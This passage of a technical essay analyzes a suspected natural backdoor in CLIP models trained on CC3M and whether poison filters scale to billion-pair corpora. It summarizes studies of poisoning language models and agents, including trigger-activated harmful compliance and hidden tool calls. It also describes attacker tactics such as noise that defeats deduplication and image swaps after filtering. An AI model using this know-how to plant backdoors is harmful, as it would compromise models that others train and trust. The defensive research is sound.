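Anyone can check the OpenCLIP result for the cake, because Huang and colleagues released the pattern and a script that applies it to the public model. Running it confirms that the pattern works but can't show why it works.

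### What the shark comparison leaves open

The cake pattern succeeded twice as often as the shark pattern on the first model and over seven times as often on the second. Huang and colleagues take this as support for a backdoor. However, the two searches differed in several ways, all of which favored the cake pattern.

The most obvious difference between the two searches is the starting pattern. A search that starts from a picture of a cake already has an image the model associates with cakes, and only has to make it smaller or stronger. The shark search started from noise and may have got stuck at a poor solution. Starting it from a photograph of a shark would have made the comparison fairer.

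The captions differed too. The cake caption appears hundreds of times in CC3M, so the model had many chances to learn which images go with it. The shark caption came from a template for classifying images and may never have appeared in the training data in that form. A model could respond strongly to a familiar caption without having a backdoor.

The list of categories also made success harder for the shark than for the cake. ImageNet includes the tiger shark and the hammerhead, so even if a pattern made every photograph look like a shark, the model could still assign many of them to those categories. ImageNet has no cake category, and the closest are ones like "candle" and "trifle", so the model would choose the added caption whenever it detected a birthday cake in the picture. If the recovered pattern still contained a clearly visible cake, the cake caption would simply be correct.

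The shark results are also high, although no backdoor is suspected for that target. Only 50 of the 50,000 validation images show great white sharks, yet the optimized pattern made the CC3M model classify nearly half of the photographs as great white sharks. Carlini and Terzis got about the same rate, 50%, with a patch they planted using 300 pairs. A high success rate for an optimized pattern is therefore weak evidence that the training data contained a trigger.

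A search can find some pattern for almost any class, so Neural Cleanse runs one for every class and looks for a class whose mask is much smaller than the rest. The evidence of a backdoor comes from comparing many classes, and the shark provides only one comparison. Repeating the search for a hundred captions, half ordinary and half repeated hundreds of times in CC3M, would show whether the cake stands out.

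### Whether the cakes are in CC12M

The OpenCLIP model gave the higher success rate, but it was trained on CC12M, and the 798 images were found in CC3M. Huang and colleagues write on their conference poster that the backdoors in CC3M were "injected" into the OpenCLIP model. For that to be true, CC12M must also contain the cake images or others very like them.

The cake images may also be in CC12M. For their own experiments, Changpinyo and colleagues removed the images that CC12M shares with CC3M, so the two collections overlap, though they don't say by how much. The cake images would have passed CC12M's filters, because its limits on image size and shape are no stricter than CC3M's and it uses the same test of whether the words fit the picture. CC12M adds a rule that at most 20% of the words in a caption can be repeats, but only "the" occurs twice in the cake caption's eleven words. It is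 uncertain whether the images were still online and whether Google's crawl reached them again before May 2020, when the researchers extracted CC12M.

If the icons are in CC12M, they might have hundreds of slightly different captions, each with its own number, because CC12M replaced people's names but otherwise kept the alt-text, including the digits. The model could still have learned to connect the icons with that family of captions, but it couldn't have memorized one sentence from hundreds of exact copies. All 798 pairs would make up about 0.006% of CC12M, a smaller share than the 0.01% in the smallest patch attacks but still more pairs than Carlini and Terzis used.

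The dataset is a public list of captions and image links, so searching its text for "candles in the form of" would do much to settle this without downloading any images. Nobody appears to have published the result. If the search finds hundreds of matches, a shared cause becomes more likely. If it finds none, and a check of the images finds no similar icons under other captions, then the OpenCLIP model would have chosen the caption for 98.92% of the photographs without training on the suspicious pairs, and the success rate would need another explanation.

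### Experiments that could decide it

The results fit at least three explanations. The repeated pairs may have taught the model a real trigger, a visual feature that brings up the cake caption whatever else is in the picture. The model may instead have memorized the cake images as whole pictures, in which case a search could easily target the caption but ordinary images could not activate it. Or the search may have found a universal adversarial pattern, pixels that exploit general weaknesses in the model and would work about as well if the cakes had never been in the corpus. In all three cases, the model may also simply recognize a cake, which would raise the success rate.

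The simplest test uses the cake images without any optimization. In a planted attack, pasting the original patch onto a test photograph triggers the backdoor. The equivalent here is to shrink an unmodified cake image, paste it into a corner of each ImageNet photograph and check which caption the model scores highest. The candidate captions should include "a photo of a birthday cake", and a second run should use cake icons from outside CC3M. If there is a backdoor, the long repeated caption should score highest even when the pasted image is small, and much more often with the CC3M icons than with the others. If the ordinary cake caption scores highest, the model is just recognizing a cake. If neither caption scores highest, the high success rate depends on what the optimization added.

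Repeating the searches with matched starting points also requires no training. Each target would get one search starting from random values and one starting from a picture of the target, with the same mask penalty and number of steps. If the cake's advantage disappears under these conditions, the published comparison mostly measured the effect of the starting pattern. Testing a pattern recovered from one model on the other would also help. A trigger that both models learned from the same icons should transfer fairly well, but some adversarial patterns also transfer, so success would be weaker evidence for a shared trigger than failure would be against it.

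These searches also need a positive control, and the deliberately backdoored models that Huang and colleagues released can serve as one. Running the same search on them with the banana caption would show how small the mask gets and how closely the recovered pattern matches the real trigger when a backdoor certainly exists. Those results would make the cake results much easier to interpret.

The most direct test is to delete the 798 pairs, retrain the CC3M model and repeat the search from the same cake image. If the success rate falls to about the level of a matched control rather than staying near 92%, the pairs caused it. Memorization might explain a fall as well as a backdoor would, so the test with pasted icons would be needed to distinguish them. Training another model with a single cake pair left in would show whether one example is enough or repetition matters. Each model would take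 about 100 A100 GPU-hours, and a second run on the full corpus would be needed to see how much the success rate varies by chance.

Until someone runs these tests, the wording in Huang and colleagues' documentation, that they "suspect" a natural backdoor, fits the evidence better than the firmer claim on the poster. The ranking found an unusual group of repeated pairs, and the search found patterns that reliably bring up their caption, but there is still no evidence that the repeated pairs caused those patterns to work. A defender can remove all but one of the 798 pairs without waiting for that evidence, because doing so has almost no downside.

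### Backdoor-like features in other released models

No one seems to have published a replication of the cake result. The closest related finding is a "natural backdoor feature" that Wang and colleagues came across in the text encoder of OpenAI's official CLIP while building their backdoor detector. They cite Huang and colleagues' method as a way to clean datasets but do not test the cake trigger.

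Their search for an artificial word vector that produces the signs of a backdoor succeeded on the official encoder too. When they loaded the vector into an image generator, the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described, much as it would with a planted trigger.

Wang and colleagues attribute the feature to inherent weaknesses of the model rather than to repeated training data, and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations. Their result makes the third explanation for the cake more plausible, since it shows that an optimizer can find backdoor-like behavior in an encoder that nobody is known to have attacked. But the cake search was harder than theirs, because it had to produce an image pattern and reach one particular caption. Their search had no fixed target and could choose any vector, including ones that match no real word.

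To tell natural features from planted ones, the detector checks how the loss changes when the vector moves slightly in two directions. Around a planted trigger, the loss surface is a smooth bowl. Around a natural feature, the surface is irregular, and the loss falls in some directions. The detector estimates the surface's curvature at many points and calculates the share of values that are positive. It reports a backdoor only if that share is at least 80% and its other conditions are met.

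The test only partly separates the two kinds. In an experiment on CLIP, raising the required share from 60% to 80% increased precision (the share of flagged models that had planted backdoors) from 63.4% to 75.7% and lowered recall from 100% to 97.3%. If the experiment used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the share of clean models that the test flagged fell from 58% to 31%. The precision and recall published for the main experiments imply that the test flagged about 13% of clean CLIP models, under the same assumption, and no clean SigLIP models.

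Someone could apply the same curvature test to the recovered cake pattern and compare it with the shark pattern and a known planted patch. A smooth, bowl-shaped surface around the cake and the patch, but not around the shark, would suggest that the cake is a learned trigger. An irregular surface around the cake would be harder to interpret, because the backdoors Wang and colleagues studied were planted by attackers who controlled the training loss and used it to tie a fixed trigger to the target. If a model learned the link from 798 repeated web images, the surface might be rougher even though the backdoor is real, so the comparison patch should come from a model poisoned only through its data.

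## Filtering a billion pairs

The largest corpora used to test local outlier scores against planted poison appear to be CC12M and RedCaps, with about 12 million pairs each. Li and colleagues timed TraceGuard on at most 591,753 pairs. Large image-text models train on hundreds of millions or billions of pairs. Any figure for a billion pairs is therefore an extrapolation, by a factor of about 80 for the outlier scores and 1,700 for TraceGuard.

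### Computing time

At the speed Huang and colleagues reported for CC3M, scoring a billion pairs would take about 435 A100 GPU-hours, and training the scoring encoder on them would take 43,000. Larger runs give similar training estimates. Huang and colleagues report 400 GPU-hours for a model trained on CC12M, and Carlini and Terzis report about 600, on older V100 cards, for 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC dataset. Scaled to a billion pairs, these come to 32,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours.

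A run of 43,000 GPU-hours takes three and a half days on 512 GPUs. A team that can train on a billion pairs can probably spare that much compute. The first run need not double the compute used for training, because ResNet-50 is small by current standards. If the final model needs ten times as much compute per pair, the first run adds 10%.

However, some evidence suggests that a small scoring encoder can miss triggers. When Carlini and Terzis varied model size, a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. ResNet-50 clearly learns the patch, but nobody has checked whether it learns everything a model many times larger would.

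Comparing the embeddings takes a small part of the scoring time. A billion pairs in batches of 2,048 require about 4 trillion distances between vectors of 1,024 numbers, which an A100 could in principle compute in minutes. Loading and embedding the images would probably take most of the 435 hours. Storing the embeddings therefore makes sense, because the scores can then be rerun with other values of $k$ without repeating that work. The embeddings take up about 4 terabytes for images and captions at half precision.

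The size of the reference sample and the order of the files hardly matter on CC3M, but they could ruin the scores on a large cluster. If 256 GPUs pool their batches, the reference sample contains about 52 triggered images at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, enough to fill a neighborhood of 16. Huang and colleagues suggest treating the batches as a sliding window over a data stream, which would suit a corpus that arrives file by file. But if the files keep pairs from one website together, an attacker's images could all land in the same window and make one another harder to detect, so the defender has to shuffle the data first.

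Accuracy may be harder to extrapolate to a billion pairs than compute. With DAO and ResNet-50, an average of 0.14% of clean pairs ranked above a patched pair on CC3M, compared with 0.46% on CC12M. For clean-label poisoned pairs, the share rose from 2.9% to 10.3%. This may be because a more varied corpus has more subjects that appear only once in a batch. If so, a billion pairs would be harder still to filter, but two corpora are too few to establish a trend.

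TraceGuard needs no first training run but still takes a lot of compute. It took three to four hours on the largest corpus, and if that time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, a billion pairs would take the same machine seven to nine months. Li and colleagues found that the time for the later steps grew more slowly than the number of pairs across their corpora, but they warn against assuming that this trend holds at any scale. Sorting time must eventually grow at least in proportion to the number of pairs.

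### Cheaper scoring encoders

There are several ways to spend less on training the encoder. The table assumes ResNet-50 and the speeds above.

| Source of the embeddings | GPU-hours, training and scoring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 passes over the whole corpus | 43,900 | Good results up to about 12 million pairs |
| One pass over the whole corpus | 1,900 | Untested |
| 30 passes over a random 10 million pairs | 870 | Untested |
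| Frozen public encoder | 435 | Density close to chance on four of five attacks, small corpora |
| Embeddings saved from earlier curation | Very few | Untested, but usually the same as a frozen encoder |

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the random shard of ten million pairs contains about 1,000 poisoned ones, over three times as many as Carlini and Terzis needed, so the encoder should learn the trigger. But it then has to recognize that trigger in the other 990 million pairs, which it wasn't trained on.

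This could make false captions harder to detect. A patched dog captioned as a banana is probably isolated partly because the encoder memorizes the picture during training. The encoder hasn't trained on images outside the shard, so only the trigger can shift their embeddings. Without the extra signal from memorization, the scores might detect false captions no better than clean-label pairs.

One could test this by planting 600 patched pairs in CC3M, training an encoder on a random half, and comparing the AUC on the two halves. The training would take only about 50 GPU-hours. The AUC on the half that the encoder didn't train on would indicate what to expect on a shard.

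A single pass over the whole corpus avoids this problem because the encoder trains on every pair once. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that includes 100,000 poisoned examples, compared with about 6,900 in 30 passes over the poisoned CC3M. But if an attacker planted only 300 pairs, the scoring encoder would get 300 exposures in its single pass, while the final model would get 9,000 over 30 passes. The final model could then learn a trigger to which the scoring encoder had little exposure.

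Another option is to briefly continue training a public encoder on the suspect corpus. Experiments with language models offer some support for this, since a few hundred additional training steps on poisoned data can install a backdoor in a half-trained model. But those experiments poisoned at least 0.1% of the data, and nobody seems to have tried using this approach to find poison.

### What stays in the corpus

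At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a billion pairs contain 100,000 poisoned ones. A filter with 95% recall leaves 5,000 of them in the dataset. On the 2.3-million-pair copy of CC3M, the same poisoning rate and recall leave about 12.

Removing more pairs catches more of the poisoned ones but also discards more clean data. At this size, removing the 10% with the highest outlier scores discards 100 million pairs, of which at most one in a thousand is poisoned. If DAO ranked the patched pairs as well as it did on CC3M, up to 1,400 of them could remain. Leaving fewer than 300 would require a recall above 99.7%.

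An attacker might instead plant only 1,000 pairs in the billion. A filter with 95% recall would leave only 50, but the defender would have much more trouble noticing the attack. At SLOF's 0.25% false positive rate on the patch, the flagged set would contain about 2.5 million clean pairs and 950 poisoned ones, too few to find by inspecting a sample by hand. Counting words would hardly help either. If "banana" appears in 0.07% of ordinary captions, as before, it would be only about one and a half times as common among the flagged pairs as in ordinary captions.

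It matters a great deal whether 5,000 poisoned pairs, or 1,000, can backdoor a model trained on a billion. 5,000 pairs are 0.0005% of the corpus, which may be too small a share to have any effect, but they are far more than enough if the attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share.

### Number or share

The best evidence that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, rather than their share of the data, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, each with an ordinary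 opening followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest model.

In this experiment, model size and data size mostly grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have compensated for the dilution. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, so they tested the effect of data size alone only over a fourfold range. In a second experiment, they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. This time the poison was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Success depended mainly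 on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into each batch made the attack less efficient, and the researchers suspect that the attack needs a certain number of separate training steps that include poison.

They also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026), on backdoors that make language-model agents issue hidden tool calls, reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and installation became common at about 1,000. However, the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four. The threshold is also several times higher than the 250 documents used in the gibberish attack, so there is no universal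 threshold to apply to CLIP.

The closest counterpart for contrastive training is an experiment by Carlini and Terzis, who held the number of patched pairs at 300 and varied the size of the corpus. Corpus size had little effect on the attack. Yao and colleagues instead kept the poisoning rate fixed and enlarged the corpus, so the number of poisoned pairs grew with the clean data. On both CC3M and YFCC, the attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then leveled off. If success depended only on the poisoning rate, it should have stayed flat.

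Some other results fit less well with the idea that only the number of poisoned pairs matters. Their attack with only 75 pairs weakened in the largest corpora, so dilution matters near the threshold. Targeted poisoning of the 15-million-pair YFCC subset succeeded 20% of the time with 15 poisoned pairs, while three pairs had succeeded 40% of the time on CC3M. The poisoned share was the same, but the attack on YFCC used five times as many pairs and succeeded half as often. Carlini and Terzis conclude that YFCC isn't much harder to poison. With 32 models per setting, the difference could partly be chance, but it doesn't show that the number alone determines success.

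*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It analyzes a single artificial neuron with a quadratic response, trained on two clouds of random points, some of them carrying a trigger. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned fraction and $\alpha$ the strength of trigger that the attack needs. Then

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{ without feature learning,}\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{ with it.}$$

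With feature learning, the neuron adapts to detect the trigger instead of only reweighting fixed features. Going from 300 pairs in 3 million to 300 in a billion cuts $\pi$ by a factor of 333. To compensate, the trigger would have to be 18 times stronger without feature learning, but only about 4 times stronger with it.

This explains why dilution might matter less than one would expect, but it doesn't show that the number of poisoned pairs, rather than their share of the data, determines whether an attack works. The formula still includes the share, and the analysis leaves training on a finite number of samples to future work. It is also unclear whether an attacker could make a patch four times stronger. Carlini and Terzis found that, at a poisoning rate of 0.0025%, patches of 2×2 pixels failed, 4×4 began to work and 16×16 worked better, but larger ones brought no significant gain.

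These experiments also don't cover the larger batches often used to train on a billion pairs. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024 pairs, while runs at that scale often use tens of thousands, so each poisoned pair has much less weight in the step where it appears. That could weaken an attack with a fixed number of pairs, unless the larger batches also come with larger steps.

In contrastive training datasets of up to about 3 million pairs, the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share, but a billion-pair dataset is over 300 times larger. A defender would be prudent to assume that a few thousand poisoned pairs are enough for an attack, because wrongly assuming they are too few would do more harm. An informative experiment would plant 300 patched pairs in one copy of a 100-million-pair corpus and 10,000 in another. Each training run would take about 4,300 A100 GPU-hours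 with ResNet-50.

On that assumption, filtering with a random shard is likely to miss small attacks. A shard of ten million pairs would contain 300 poisoned pairs only if the full billion contained 30,000. An attack with 1,000 pairs would leave about ten in the shard, and the scoring encoder would probably never learn the trigger.

### Approximate neighbor search

SLOF and DAO don't need to search all billion embeddings, and doing so would make them miss groups of poisoned pairs. TraceGuard does search the whole corpus, and a search for tight clusters would too. Comparing every image with every other means computing about $5\times10^{17}$ distances. The arithmetic alone would take perhaps 3,000 A100 GPU-hours, so it isn't impossible, but moving the data and tracking neighbors would add a lot to that.

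Approximate methods avoid most of these comparisons. The one in TraceGuard is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). It links each embedding to some of its near neighbors and arranges the links in layers, with few points in the top layer and all of them in the bottom one. A search works as follows:

1. Start at a fixed point in the top layer.
2. Move to whichever linked point is closest to the query, and repeat until no link leads closer.
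3. Go down one layer and continue from there.
4. In the bottom layer, explore a short list of the best candidates and return the $k$ closest.

The search examines only a tiny fraction of the corpus, so it sometimes misses a true neighbor. A missed neighbor makes an image's k-distance too large, which can make a clean image wrongly look isolated. The search could also miss a group of triggered images, which may be a worse error for a defender who wants to find such groups. If the group is tight and far from everything else, few links may lead into it, and a search that starts outside it could fail to reach it. This risk follows from how the search works, but nobody appears to have measured it on poisoned data. The defender can check by running an exact search for a few thousand random images and some planted ones, then comparing the neighbors with those the approximate search found.

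### Deduplication as a partial filter

Builders of large corpora often remove near-duplicates, which might also remove repeated poison. SemDeDup (2023) clusters embeddings with k-means, compares the items within each cluster, and keeps one from each set whose similarity exceeds a threshold. With a billion images in 50,000 equal clusters, this takes about $10^{13}$ comparisons, 50,000 times fewer than comparing every image with every other.

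Semantic deduplication should work well against targeted poisoning, which repeats one picture with many captions. Adding a little noise to each copy defeats exact matching but barely changes the embedding, so semantic deduplication would still reduce hundreds of copies to one or a few. It would do the same to "no longer available" notices and probably to many of the birthday cakes. But an attacker could optimize the noise to push the copies apart in the embedding space. Carlini and Terzis expect this to remain possible, because a neural duplicate detector is as vulnerable to adversarial examples as any other neural network.

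In a frozen encoder, patched photographs of different scenes, such as a dog and a beach, are probably about as dissimilar as the originals. Even in a backdoored model, triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, so a threshold of 0.95 would keep nearly all of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would catch more of them, but also vast numbers of clean images that show the same kind of thing.

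Deduplication can even raise the poisoning rate. If it deletes 30% of the clean pairs and none of the poisoned ones, the rate rises from 0.01% to 0.014%. The increase matters little if the attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than the rate, but deduplication still doesn't help because that number hasn't changed.

### Filtering again after each download

Images behind a list of links may change after filtering, since anyone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the images it hosted. The filter therefore has to run on the files used for training, preferably after resizing, because resizing can blur a small trigger patch.

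The simplest solution is to download the images once and keep them. At 25 kilobytes per image, a billion images take 25 terabytes. The defender should also store a hash with each score, so that if the images must be downloaded again, only new or changed files need rescoring. That may still be most of them. In CC3M, 62% of the images still online in 2023 failed the hash check. At that rate, the defender would have to rescore 620 million of a billion pairs, which would take about 270 GPU-hours.

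The encoder is the harder problem, because the one trained on the first download has learned the triggers in that download. If an attacker adds a new trigger before the second download, the old encoder is no better at detecting it than any other frozen encoder, so rescoring with it doesn't fully repeat the filter. Training the old encoder further on the changed files might be enough, but this is also untested.

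### What builders of large corpora do now

Most published curation work is meant to improve data quality. Li and colleagues cite LAION, DataComp and MetaCLIP as studies of large-scale selection and balancing, along with newer filters that use generated captions or learned quality judgments. They treat malicious influence as a separate target. None of the large-corpus work they cite is presented as a poison filter, but these citations don't show what companies do privately.

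Quality filters remove some poison by accident. Li and colleagues found that CLIPScore filtering catches nearly all patched pairs with false captions, so a corpus that has passed such a filter should contain little poison of that kind. The remaining poison would tend to have plausible captions, and the outlier scores are weakest on clean-label pairs. The scores' near-perfect AUCs on false captions may therefore overstate how much they would help with an already curated corpus.

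This protection disappears if an attacker swaps the images after the builder has run the quality filter. The captions stay the same, and nobody reruns the filter to catch the new pairs, which would now fail it. A downloader who embeds every pair for outlier scoring can recompute the image-caption similarity with almost no extra computation, ideally using a public encoder that predates the swap.

Balancing, which limits how many captions about a common subject enter the corpus, may also help, though no one seems to have tested it against backdoors. Suppose a billion pairs include 701,000 with captions about bananas, 1,000 of them poisoned. If the builder keeps a random 20,000 of the banana pairs, about 29 poisoned ones would remain. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a subject rare enough to stay under the limit.
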